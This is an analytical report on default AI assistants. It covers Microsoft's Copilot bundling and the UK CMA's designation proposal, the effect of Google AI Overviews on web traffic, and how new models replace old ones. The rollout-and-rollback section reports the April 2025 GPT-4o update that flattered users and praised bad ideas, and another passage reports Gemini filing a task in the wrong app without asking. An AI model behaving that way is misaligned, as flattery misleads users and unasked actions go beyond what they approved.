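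Microsoft and the anonymous provider disagree about how large that second part is. Microsoft told the CMA that customers can add AI tools from Google, Anthropic and others through "the same extensibility points and APIs that Microsoft itself uses". It also supports the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI systems to data. The provider replied, in effect, that the best access is restricted. Outside agents can use Work IQ, the layer that gives Copilot information about an organisation's people, documents and conversations, only if the customer holds a Copilot licence. The provider concedes that other interfaces may offer some of the same information.

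If the provider is right, a firm that wants a fully informed outside assistant has to buy Copilot first. It then has little reason to pay for a second assistant, and making Copilot cheaper to decline wouldn't help. The provider wants the CMA to consider requiring Microsoft to build its own AI products using only publicly available interfaces. Microsoft would lose little under that rule if outsiders already have the same access, so its reaction would help show whether they do.

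Copilot can work on company files even if the employer has not bought the full version. According to Microsoft, an employee can add a personal Microsoft 365 subscription to the app, open a document from the company's storage and use Copilot on it. Copilot can still access only what the employee's work account can open. The consumer price rise thus gave many people an assistant that they can use on work files without a connector.

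Any model behind Copilot benefits from this access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that these models include Claude by default for UK users from 9 December 2026.

### What workers use

Despite these advantages, few of Microsoft's customers pay for Copilot. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that it had sold 15 million Copilot seats, against about 450 million paid Microsoft 365 seats at businesses and other organisations. That is 3.3%, the figure CPO Magazine gave in an article arguing that "almost nobody wants to pay for it". At list price, those seats would still bring in over $5 billion a year, so sales were poor only relative to the number of people Microsoft could offer Copilot to.

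Employers decide whether to buy Copilot, so the 3.3% figure doesn't show how many workers like it. Many employers may have judged that $30 a month for every employee was too much when Copilot Chat was free. Holmes and McLaughlin reported that more customers were using Microsoft's copilots but that many weren't paying. Including an assistant in office software seems to increase its use without reliably leading to sales of the expensive version.

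Some employers have paid for a competitor instead. Thurrott's *Report Confirms Microsoft's Copilot Struggles* summarised a Bloomberg report from 2025 that Microsoft's business customers were taking up ChatGPT. OpenAI then had more than 3 million paying business users, 50% more than at the start of the year. Bloomberg's examples included the drug maker Amgen, which had announced plans to buy Copilot for 20,000 employees. A year later, its staff were using ChatGPT. Many of them had presumably got used to ChatGPT at home, which gave OpenAI an advantage despite Microsoft's contracts with employers.

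Other firms pay for both the included assistant and a rival. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) describes a 26-person firm that subscribes to both ChatGPT and Copilot. The pricing example assumed that each employee needs only one assistant, which isn't true here. If a rival assistant can do something the included one can't, as is probably the case with coding, its vendor is selling an additional product rather than a replacement and can charge for its full value.

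Firms may not keep paying for two assistants. In its decision on Microsoft Teams, the European Commission found that most customers "tend to centralise on one product over time", usually the one they already have and regard as free. The anonymous provider expects firms to do the same with assistants. If they do, ChatGPT's current popularity at work is a weaker guide to which assistant they will settle on than it seems. But assistants' abilities are changing much faster than those of meeting software did, and a firm has more reason to keep a second assistant if a different company has the best model every few months.

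### The consumer cases

Two regulators have challenged how Microsoft told household customers about the 2025 price rise. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by giving them two options, accepting Copilot at the higher price or cancelling. The annual Personal plan had risen from A$109 to A$159. According to the regulator, customers learned about the Classic plan only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised in November and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to Classic.

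The CMA opened a similar investigation on 29 July 2026. Stanciuc reported that the CMA is examining whether Microsoft misled Personal and Family customers when it raised prices and added Copilot, and suggests that Microsoft did not make the Classic plan obvious to existing subscribers.

Both cases are about disclosure. Microsoft could comply fully by announcing the cheaper plan prominently and still include Copilot in the more expensive one. That would help other assistant makers somewhat, since a cheaper plan only affects competition if customers know they can choose it. It would not help people who subscribed after Microsoft closed the Classic plan to new customers.

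### Britain's proposal to designate Microsoft

On 16 October 2026, in its case about business software, the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status, a designation for companies with "substantial and entrenched market power" in a digital activity in the UK. Ingham (2026) explained in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the status does not imply wrongdoing. Once a company has the status, the CMA can set rules for it. Google already has the status for search, and Apple and Google have it for their mobile platforms.

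The proposal covers PC operating systems, office suites, security software, server operating systems, and databases. The CMA provisionally found that Microsoft has a strong position in all five and attributed this to the barriers customers face when switching. These include commercial practices and the advantages of products that work together (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The CMA has not found that including Copilot harms competition, but it plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether other providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

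The anonymous provider also described some ordinary barriers to switching. A consultant whose client uses PowerPoint needs it too, because slides made in another program may look different on the client's screen. Staff have often used the same programs for their whole careers. The provider stands to gain from a designation, but these examples are credible without relying on its word. The CMA also hired Jigsaw Research to study how UK organisations buy business software, what alternatives they have and whether they could move to them. The study is qualitative, so it can explain why firms stay but can't reliably show how many would leave if Microsoft raised its prices.

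Microsoft disagrees with the proposal. It told the CMA in June that the five kinds of product have different customers and competitors and do not form a single "ecosystem". It pointed to firms that combine Microsoft 365 with other companies' products, citing data from Okta, which sells software for managing logins. Okta's customers are an unusual sample because each has bought from Okta a kind of product that Microsoft also sells. Microsoft also argued that the growth of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude is inconsistent with Microsoft having entrenched power.

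ITIF made much the same argument before the proposal came out. It wrote that Copilot's power is "clearly not substantial", that Google Workspace has long been gaining share, and that ordinary competition law can deal with any harmful tying. As proof, it cited the European Union's Teams case, which ended with binding commitments, but five years after Slack, a competitor, complained. An AI company that waited that long might have lost its chance to compete.

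Copilot's low sales do not settle whether Microsoft should have the status, because the CMA's proposal rests on the power of the suite and the other products, not on Copilot's share of assistants. The sales matter more in deciding what rules to impose. If Microsoft has offered Copilot to its customers for years and most still won't pay for it, the suite has not yet given Microsoft control of workplace AI, and strict rules on bundling are less urgent. The same may not be true of rules on access to data, since access becomes more valuable as assistants start to carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

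Both sides think AI will change Microsoft's position over the next five years, the period the CMA must consider. Microsoft and ITIF expect AI to weaken it by making office software easier to build. The anonymous provider expects AI to strengthen it, because an assistant's usefulness depends on the information it can reach, and in most large British organisations that information is held in Microsoft's systems. Both predictions could be right, because Microsoft could keep its position through a different part of the suite. Firms could come to care much less about Word, since any good assistant can write a document, and much more about where their mail, calendars and permissions are held.

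The roadmap the CMA published with its proposal lists cloud licensing, the ability of products to work together, AI features and security software as areas for possible further work, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, a critic of Microsoft, urged the CMA to impose rules without delay, arguing that the longer it waits, the more customers will be locked into Microsoft's software and cloud services.

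On 2 December the CMA published the responses to its proposal, several of them anonymous. It must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Even after a designation, the CMA would have to impose specific requirements to remove Copilot from any licence or open Work IQ to others. Until it does, Microsoft can keep selling Copilot as it does now.

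## AI answers built into Google Search

Someone who types "how long does cooked rice keep" into Google may see an AI-written answer at the top of the page without having opened an assistant. People have to notice a preinstalled app, open it and think of something to ask. Google Search users were already asking questions, so the company only had to change the results it returned. Every contract that makes Google the default search engine now also brings people to Google's AI.

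Many users may not realize that Google Search is showing them AI answers, which would make this default hard for them to reject. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, call Overviews arguably the most widely encountered use of generative AI and warn that readers may not know AI wrote the answer. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, hid Overviews from several hundred people for two weeks, and over 95% of them noticed no change or weren't sure.

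Google also faced competition from chatbots. People in one study who started using them stopped typing their questions into Google, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, and Google responded by making its search box work more like a chatbot.

### From query to answer

Google's systems decide whether a search gets an Overview. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that Overviews are more likely for longer searches, searches that begin with a question word, and searches with both a noun and a verb. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got Overviews for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Politically sensitive topics got Overviews much less often.

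The overall share depends heavily on whose searches are counted. It was 42% among Agarwal and Sen's participants in early 2026. A SparkToro study of roughly the same months put it at just over 20%, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*.

Once a search qualifies, Google's software looks for pages to draw on. It may run several related searches at once, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". For the rice question, it might also look up storage temperatures and the symptoms of food poisoning. A Gemini model then writes a short answer from the results and attaches links. On a phone, the sources may stay hidden until the user taps "Show more".

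Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in Overviews were missing from the first page of results, which suggests that Google selects them separately. They also found that the cited sites were more credible than the ordinary results beside them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found the opposite in 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025. Google may have improved its selection since then, or the two sets of queries may differ too much to compare.

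Users enter AI Mode by asking a follow-up question from an AI Overview or opening the AI Mode tab. Like the Overview, AI Mode searches the web and writes an answer, but it replaces the list of results with a conversation, so users can ask further questions without repeating the subject. In SparkToro's data for January to April 2026, only 0.34% of searches moved into AI Mode.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that AI Mode will remain a separate tab for now but that "as features work, we'll keep migrating it to the main page" (quoted in *What Our AI Mode User Behavior Study Reveals*, Indig and Johnson, 2025). However, searches in AI Mode bring in less money, which Google gave as one reason for slower growth in search revenue, according to *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026).

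Users can avoid AI Mode by not opening it, but avoiding Overviews takes more work. The "Web" filter shows only links, but the user has to select it for each search. Adding "udm=14" to the address of a results page does the same thing, and some people install browser extensions that add it automatically.

Website owners have a separate opt-out that keeps their content out of the AI answers. Google opened it worldwide on 31 August 2026, and few sites use it, according to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026). The person searching still gets an answer, written from other sites.

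### What counts as a user

Overviews reach over 2 billion users, and AI Mode had passed a billion by Google's developer conference in May 2026. The Overviews figure includes everyone whose search results contained an Overview, even people who scrolled past it, whereas AI Mode users have at least opened that mode or asked a follow-up question.

In March 2025, 58% of people in a Pew Research Center panel made at least one search that produced an AI summary, according to *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025). A monthly user count would include all of them, even though only 18% of the panel's searches produced a summary.

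The AI Mode figure is also hard to reconcile with an outside estimate. PPC Land reported that the analytics firm Similarweb estimated that AI Mode had 279 million visits in May 2026. A billion people using it in one month would make at least a billion visits. Similarweb may be missing searches made inside Google's phone apps, or many of the billion users Google reported may not have used AI Mode that month.

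In October 2026 Pichai said that the number of Google searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years and credited AI, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). He also said that questions in AI Mode were about three times as long as traditional searches, according to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. People seem to be asking Google full questions that they would once have shortened to keywords, and those searches are the most likely to trigger an Overview.

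### What happens to clicks

Chapekis and colleagues at Pew recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one.

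Google objected to the study's "flawed methodology and skewed queryset". One weakness is that the researchers collected the results pages in April, after the participants had searched, so some pages probably differed from what people had seen. The researchers also acknowledge that the comparison can't show that Overviews caused the differences. Google may show Overviews mostly for simple questions, where people would have left without clicking anyway. But the differences remained when the researchers controlled for the wording of the search and each participant's habits.

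Agarwal and Sen's experiment deals with this problem more directly. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and randomly assigned them to three groups for two weeks in early 2026. One group used Google as normal. A browser extension removed each Overview for the second group and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The extension sent the third group to AI Mode for every search.

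| Outcome | Normal Google | Overviews hidden | AI Mode only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where Google would show an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | – |
| The same, Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 | – |
| The same, Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 | – |
| Clicks per search, where Google would show no Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 | – |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
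| Searches with no outside click, all searches | 60% | 50% | 70% |

*The clicks exclude advertisements.*

Overviews cut clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared, a figure Agarwal and Sen revised to 39.8% in a later summary. Within the normal Google group, searches with an Overview drew 40% fewer clicks than searches without one, almost the same gap. The Pew researchers were right to be cautious about cause, but in this experiment the kind of search explains little of the difference.

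Nearly all the lost clicks came from searches with the Overview at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of Overviews. Google might place Overviews lower when people are searching for a particular website, so the table doesn't prove that moving them down would restore the clicks.

The reduction over all searches was smaller, from 0.64 clicks to 0.52, or about 19%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages as Google introduced Overviews in the United States. They estimated that visits from search fell by about 5%, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, though Google disputes the measure. This measure dilutes the effect further, because many of the visits would have come from searches without an Overview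 or from readers in other countries.

A second randomized experiment, by Stephanie Wang and four colleagues, had 1,100 participants and found an effect in the same direction. Removing both AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside site by 8.8 percentage points, and giving people only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points, according to Lazuk's summary, *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (2026).

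People in both experiments disliked having only AI Mode. In the second, they reported less trust and satisfaction, and the share using a competing search engine rose by 11.2 percentage points. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, many dropped out or installed an extension to restore the ordinary results, so the AI Mode figures in the table come from the people who minded it least. Google can evidently add an AI answer to its results page without losing users, but replacing the whole page could lead some to switch even though Google is the default.

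### Tracing the 75% figure

The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) states that roughly 75% of AI Mode searches "reportedly never send users anywhere else on the web". The group, which campaigns against monopolies, gives no source for the figure.

The most likely origin is a 2025 study by Indig and Johnson. They recorded 37 Americans doing seven set tasks in AI Mode, in about 250 sessions. In roughly three-quarters of the sessions, the participant never left the AI Mode pane. Two tasks required participants to put a product in a shop's basket, and these produced two-thirds of all outside clicks. The result therefore reflects the mix of tasks more than AI Mode searches in general.

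Other samples produced very different results. Semrush, which sells marketing software, analyzed US desktop searches from May to July 2025 and found that 92–94% of AI Mode sessions included no click to an outside website. Stan Ventures reported that 70% of sessions in which people were looking for a local business included a click to a website.

The 75% figure would be a moderate increase over the available baselines. SparkToro found that 68% of all US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click, and the figure was 60% in Agarwal and Sen's normal Google group. AI Mode does seem to send people to fewer websites, but the experiments are much better evidence for that than the 75% claim.

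### Google and its critics

In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Google wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, that the clicks were of higher quality, and that people were happier with search. The claim about total clicks could be consistent with the experiments' results. The experiments compared search with and without Overviews at the same time, while Google compared one year with the next, and people may have searched more over that year for many reasons.

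Agarwal and Sen found no support for the other two claims. People who clicked through to a website from a page with an Overview stayed no longer than people who clicked from a page without one, and were just as likely to leave quickly. Average ratings for satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding things were between 4.0 and 4.1 out of 5 with or without Overviews. Hiding Overviews also had no detectable effect on how much people searched, though the estimate is too rough to rule out a 10% change in either direction.

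Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, concludes from this research that Overviews take traffic from publishers and give users nothing. The evidence on publishers is strong, but the claim about users goes too far, because a survey at the end of two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each of forty searches. Some sites get substantial traffic from the AI features. One site that opted out estimated that the features had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*), though in Agarwal and Sen's data, links inside Overviews brought only about 8% of clicks.

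### Seeing an answer and relying on it

A person who clicks on nothing may have read the AI Overview and believed it, found the answer in the text under an ordinary link, or given up. Search researchers call it "good abandonment" when someone leaves because the results page gave them what they needed, but they can't distinguish this from a failed search using click logs alone.

In the experiment, people clicked through to a website in 28 of every 100 searches that triggered an Overview when it was showing, and in 46 when it was hidden. If we assume that an Overview never prompts a click that wouldn't otherwise have happened, it replaced a website visit in 18 of every 100 searches. In another 54, people wouldn't have clicked either way, and we can't tell whether they used the Overview, ignored it or never saw it.

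Those 18 are the best available evidence of reliance at scale, because people accepted the page with the Overview instead of opening a source they would otherwise have opened. The effect was larger among people who said they were comfortable with AI tools, which is expected if they were using the answers. It was also larger among people over 37.

Small studies that observe people making decisions give more direct evidence. In Citation Labs' *The Funnel's New Gatekeeper*, 48 people made shortlists of products to buy. Of the shortlists made in AI Mode, 74% came straight from the AI's output, and 64% of participants did not click on anything. People using ordinary results were more likely to cross-check sources. Citation Labs sells services to companies that want to appear in AI answers. The participants were also not spending their own money, so they may have checked less than they would for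 a real purchase.

Chapekis and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Desheng Hu and others, which found Overviews on 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy. Some of the answers were inconsistent, and many lacked medical warnings. If readers follow a cited source only 1% of the time, few will catch such problems by checking the sources. *The Rise of AI Search* found that references significantly increased people's trust in AI answers, so the links may even make readers less cautious.

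The same study found less variety in AI answers than in traditional results in every category of information it examined. Less varied answers do not necessarily narrow what people go on to read. The Washington Post randomly showed some readers an AI answer, citing up to five of its articles, above the results of its site search. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared 10,922 of those readers with 26,639 who saw only ordinary results, and concluded that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse. But the Post's answers pointed to its own articles, which it wanted people to open, while Google's often replace visits to other sites.

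## How a new model takes over an existing assistant's place

Model replacement is when a company updates an existing product to use a new model and users make no new choice. Google has done this with AI Overviews several times since 2024, moving it to newer Gemini models. The box at the top of the results page looked much the same after each change.

The simplest kind of replacement is a *version update*. The phone or browser sends the user's request to the company's servers as before, but a different model there writes the answer. The product keeps its name and the user has nothing to install, so people may notice only a small change in the answers, or nothing at all.

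In an *assistant replacement*, the company retires one assistant and gives its button and spoken phrase to another. Users can see the change because the name and abilities are different, but they didn't choose it. Siri AI only partly fits this description, since the assistant was rebuilt but kept the old name.

A company can also widen what an assistant may do, from answering questions to acting in other apps. This *expansion of powers* may arrive with a new model or long after it, and it can differ by country. *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most* (Singh, 2026) compared the two assistants in India. Siri AI could add tasks to TickTick, a to-do app, and put groceries in a basket at Blinkit, a delivery service. Gemini put a task meant for TickTick into Google Tasks without asking first. In North America, though, Gemini can buy groceries through Instacart. Mistakes matter more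 when an assistant can place orders, because the user has to cancel a wrong order but can ignore a bad answer.

### From Google Assistant to Gemini on Android

Google made the switch to Gemini optional at first. In February 2024 it released a Gemini app for Android, and people could make Gemini their phone's assistant by downloading the app or opting in through Google Assistant, according to Google's *Bard becomes Gemini*. Android Authority described the switch as a complete replacement. For anyone who accepted, "Hey Google" and a long press of the power button both opened Gemini. However, some of Gemini's voice features still ran on Google Assistant, and Google told users they could switch back if Gemini lacked a feature they relied on.

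A year later, *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini* (Marquardt, 2025) announced Google's plan to remove Google Assistant from most phones by the end of 2025. Millions of people had already switched, and Google had added some of the features they asked for most, such as timers, music and actions from the lock screen. In December Google moved the change into 2026, saying it wanted to "deliver a seamless transition" (quoted in BGR's *Google Mysteriously Delays Gemini Replacing Google Assistant On Its Devices*, 2025). The Next Web attributed the delay to gaps in Gemini's abilities, which is plausible given users' later complaints.

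In early August 2026 Google emailed people still using Google Assistant to tell them it would start removing the assistant a month later. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* (2026) reproduced the email. The removal would take a few weeks to reach everyone, and nobody could switch back afterwards. It would also apply to watches, headphones and cars that get their assistant from the phone. Cars with Google's software built in would keep Google Assistant for the time being, as would phones that can't run Gemini. Gemini needs at least 2GB of memory and Android 9, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant*.

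When the email went out, the Gemini app still had a "Switch to Google Assistant" option (Li, 2026, *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September*). The option disappeared at the end of September. On the 28th, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026) reported that the removal seemed to be reaching users widely. The same day, Kellen could not find the option anywhere in the settings of a Pixel 11 Pro (2026, *I Tried to Switch to Google Assistant But It's Gone*). Kellen suspected an update to the Google app that had reached the phone about an hour earlier. If that is right, Google did not need a new version of Android to remove the option, and the change required no action from people who leave automatic updates on.

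Droid Life (2026) summed up the remaining choice as Gemini or no assistant. That is true of Google's own assistants, though Android still lets people select another company's. This doesn't help anyone who wants Google's previous assistant back.

Google has moved more slowly on smart speakers and displays, where Gemini for Home has been optional since autumn 2025 and becomes compulsory on 2 August 2027, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*. Meanwhile, Google has been nudging people to switch. One speaker owner quoted by Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, gave in to get rid of the notifications. Google also removed features from Google Assistant in 2024 and 2025, so anyone who compares the two today is comparing Gemini with a reduced version of Google Assistant. Steele describes the second round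 of removals as aimed at moving devices to Gemini, and some users believe that Google made the old assistant worse on purpose.

### What users gained and lost

Gemini can handle requests that Google Assistant couldn't. In Google's examples, a user asks it to find the restaurant tips a friend sent by email, or to set the living room lights for a film but leave the reading lamp alone. Google also reports, without figures, that people in side-by-side tests were more successful with Gemini because it understands ordinary language better. Google says some simple requests may take longer because the models are larger.

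Simple requests were the main reason some people used Google Assistant. Sharma (2026), in *Users say 'Gemini as the Google Assistant is a disaster'*, collected complaints from Reddit. One person said Gemini usually failed to place phone calls, or rang a nearby business with a similar name. Another had used Google Assistant mostly for kitchen timers, found Gemini unreliable, and now asks a partner with an iPhone to set them. Drivers said Gemini often failed to recognize a contact when they wanted directions to that person's house. Several disliked long explanations of why Gemini couldn't do something that used to take a second. Simons adds that Google Assistant could carry out some commands offline, which the Gemini app can't.

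*Survey shows dropping Assistant for Gemini was one of Google's biggest blunders* (Walker, 2026) reports the results of an Android Authority poll that drew more than 1,300 votes. In the poll, 42% called Gemini a downgrade and wanted the old assistant back, 13% called it an improvement, and 37% gave mixed answers, including 16% who thought it good at "AI tasks" but weak on basic commands. Sharma's article about the complaints carried the poll, so unhappy users were probably more likely to see it and vote, and the 42% is not a reliable estimate for Android users in general. The weakness on basic commands is easier to believe, because the poll, the Reddit threads and, in a milder form, Google's description all mention it.

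In November, some owners of Google's Pixel phones also complained on Reddit that "Geminification" had "ruined" their phones (Wood, 2026, *Google Pixel owners say 'Geminification' has 'ruined' their phones*). Another post, against AI features on Pixels generally, drew nearly 700 upvotes and 300 comments (Droid Life, *Owners Voice Displeasure With AI-Ification of Pixel Phones*). The thread was busy, but its participants were a tiny fraction of Pixel owners.

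A Reddit user found a way to switch back to Google Assistant, which involves uninstalling the updates to the Google app, opening the Google Assistant app from the Play Store, and choosing Google Assistant when the phone offers a choice. Rao (2026), in *Tired of Gemini?*, tried this on a Pixel and it worked. This fits Kellen's suspicion that an update to the Google app had removed the option. Rao expects the workaround to be temporary, and presumably it lasts only until the app updates again.

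Some of the problems may also be temporary. A November 2026 update to Gemini for Home cut delays, and several speaker owners praised it. One owner who had switched the year before told other Reddit users that the devices had gone "from unusable to usable", so by that account an early switcher had put up with a bad assistant for much of the year.

### What the new model inherits

A new model starts with most of what the old one had, though a version update carries over more than an assistant replacement does.

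| What passes | Version update under the same name | Gemini's takeover from Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | The same app, button or search box | "Hey Google" and the power button |
| Account | The user stays signed in | The same Google account |
| Permissions | No change | Those the user gave the Google app, which still controls the assistant |
| Stored history | Saved conversations and memories stay | Some preferences and history, including recent calls and messages |
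| Links to apps | The same connections | Some of them; users report broken ones |
| Habit | Complete | People use the same phrase and button, but some old commands fail |

Google says that in most countries it automatically checks a user's recent calls and messages made through Google Assistant so that Gemini can work out whom they want to reach. Google decides which history to move to the new assistant.

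An old assistant's test results do not apply to the model that replaces it. Google learned from years of use how often its old assistant misheard a name or missed an alarm. A new model can be better on average and still fail at tasks the old one nearly always got right, so the company has to test those tasks again.

Trust is more awkward, because users may trust the new model before they know whether it is reliable. The person with the kitchen timers quickly found that Gemini was unreliable, but misplaced trust can last much longer when people can't check the answers.

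Permission to use data is not consent to every new power an assistant gains. Suppose a woman let her phone's assistant read her contacts so that she could place calls by voice. A more capable model with the same permission could work out which of them are her relatives and write to them on her behalf. The permission screen would look the same, but she never considered this use when she agreed. Companies can ask again when they widen an assistant's powers, as Apple does to some extent with the opt-in for Siri AI.

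### One update, from rollout to rollback

A ChatGPT update went wrong in April 2025, and OpenAI published an unusually full account of it. ChatGPT is a standalone app, but a company updating a default assistant can go through the same stages.

1. *Testing.* OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.
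2. *Trial.* OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.
3. *Rollout.* It began sending the new version to everyone on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.
4. *Monitoring.* Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT flattering them and praising bad ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that this was not acceptable.
5. *Rollback.* Late on Sunday it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which was the quickest partial fix. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

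OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it to users, although about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It promised to announce such updates in future.

A small trial like OpenAI's is good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. If an assistant handles 100 million requests a day, testing a new model on 1% of them for one day covers a million requests. If the company sees no serious failures in that million, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) puts the true rate below 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. At full scale, that still allows up to 300 serious failures a day. The calculation also holds only if the company recognizes failures when they occur. In April 2025, trial users liked the flattering model, so a larger trial might only have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update.

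Google Assistant's users had much more warning than OpenAI's, with a public announcement in March 2025 and an email a month before the removal began. But OpenAI could restore the previous version in a day because it was still available. Going back would be a large project for Google once it has dismantled the old assistant and moved everyone's watches and cars to Gemini.

### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

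On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu. Many people had built their workflows around GPT-4o, and some were attached to its warmer manner. They protested on Reddit and X, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. The software that chose between faster and slower versions of GPT-5 also broke down for part of the first day, which made the new model seem worse than it was.

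Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and it returned to their menus the following week. He called suddenly withdrawing models that people depended on "a mistake". Free users had to stay with GPT-5.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day by then. That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because free users couldn't choose it. It also suggests that defaults matter inside standalone apps, since ChatGPT opened with a newer model unless the subscriber picked another from the menu, and few kept doing so.

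OpenAI and Google each removed something familiar without asking users, and users complained that the replacement was worse at what they cared about. OpenAI gave in within days. Google had postponed its change by most of a year, but it did not bring Google Assistant back after removing it from phones, and in November it set the date for removing it from speakers too.

Part of the reason may be that OpenAI's angriest users were paying every month and could cancel, while Android users pay nothing for Google Assistant. But the two cases differ in other ways. OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for software developers, so it could restore the model cheaply, whereas Google would have had to maintain a second assistant on phones, watches and cars. Google had also given people more than a year to get used to the idea of a replacement.

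### Who can keep an old version

Developers who used GPT-4o in their own programs did not lose access to it in August 2025. They reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), where they can *pin* a version by giving its exact name. The name "gpt-4o" refers to whichever version OpenAI currently recommends, while "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" always refers to the version from that date. A developer who pins the dated version can run old requests through its successor, compare the answers, and switch when the results are good enough.

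Pinning lasts only until the supplier retires the version. Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Microsoft has let customers who run OpenAI's models on its cloud choose to upgrade automatically when a new default version comes out, upgrade automatically when the current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. If customers choose the last option and don't upgrade manually, their program stops working on the retirement date.

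Firms that buy a finished assistant have less control. Microsoft chooses which models Copilot offers, and although administrators may be able to refuse a supplier, that doesn't let them keep last year's version. Firms do tend to get more warning than consumers. Google promised to notify Workspace administrators before it moved work accounts from Google Assistant to Gemini. OpenAI let business customers keep GPT-4o inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 2026, seven weeks after individuals lost it.

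Consumers mostly can't pin a model. A paid chatbot may list older models in a menu, but the company decides how long they stay there. iPhone owners can go back to Siri Classic for now. Companies have sound reasons not to offer more. Each old model takes up computing power, and people who stay on one keep its known faults, including any that attackers have learned to exploit. For example, some users might well have kept the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 if they could have pinned it.

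### Choosing the product, and leaving it

Default assistants differ from standalone apps in how people come to use them. ChatGPT's users chose it, and could have known that OpenAI changes its models often. Someone who bought a Galaxy phone in 2022 got Google Assistant with it. Gemini replaced Google Assistant four years later, so this person has had two assistants from Google without choosing either.

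A default assistant is also harder to leave than a standalone app. A ChatGPT user who dislikes a new model can install Claude in a minute and lose only some saved conversations. An Android user can install Claude or ChatGPT just as fast, but also has to change the phone's settings to open it from the power button, and "Hey Google" won't open it at all.

Google can therefore put a new model in front of people who wouldn't have chosen it and won't bother to remove it, but it can't make them use it for everything. For example, someone can still have Gemini as their phone's default assistant but now ask a partner to set the kitchen timer.

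## Who is in control when one company owns the device and another supplies the model

An iPhone owner who asks Siri AI to find a hotel booking gets an answer from models that Apple built with Google. If Apple switched Siri to another company's technology next year, most owners would presumably keep using it. If Google ended the partnership instead, few would switch to the Gemini app, since many never knew that Google had a part in Siri.

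When two companies share a default assistant, the one that users would stay with after a split controls the default position. On the iPhone, that company is Apple. But Apple's control is weaker if no other supplier's model is good enough, or if switching suppliers takes two years. The supplier's training may also shape the answers in ways that Apple can't easily undo.

### ChatGPT inside the old Siri

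Apple and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to make ChatGPT available through Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, once the device's owner had set up the ChatGPT extension, Siri offered to pass a request to ChatGPT whenever Apple's software determined that ChatGPT might have a useful answer. Apple hid users' IP addresses from OpenAI and barred OpenAI from training on requests from people who hadn't signed in to a ChatGPT account.

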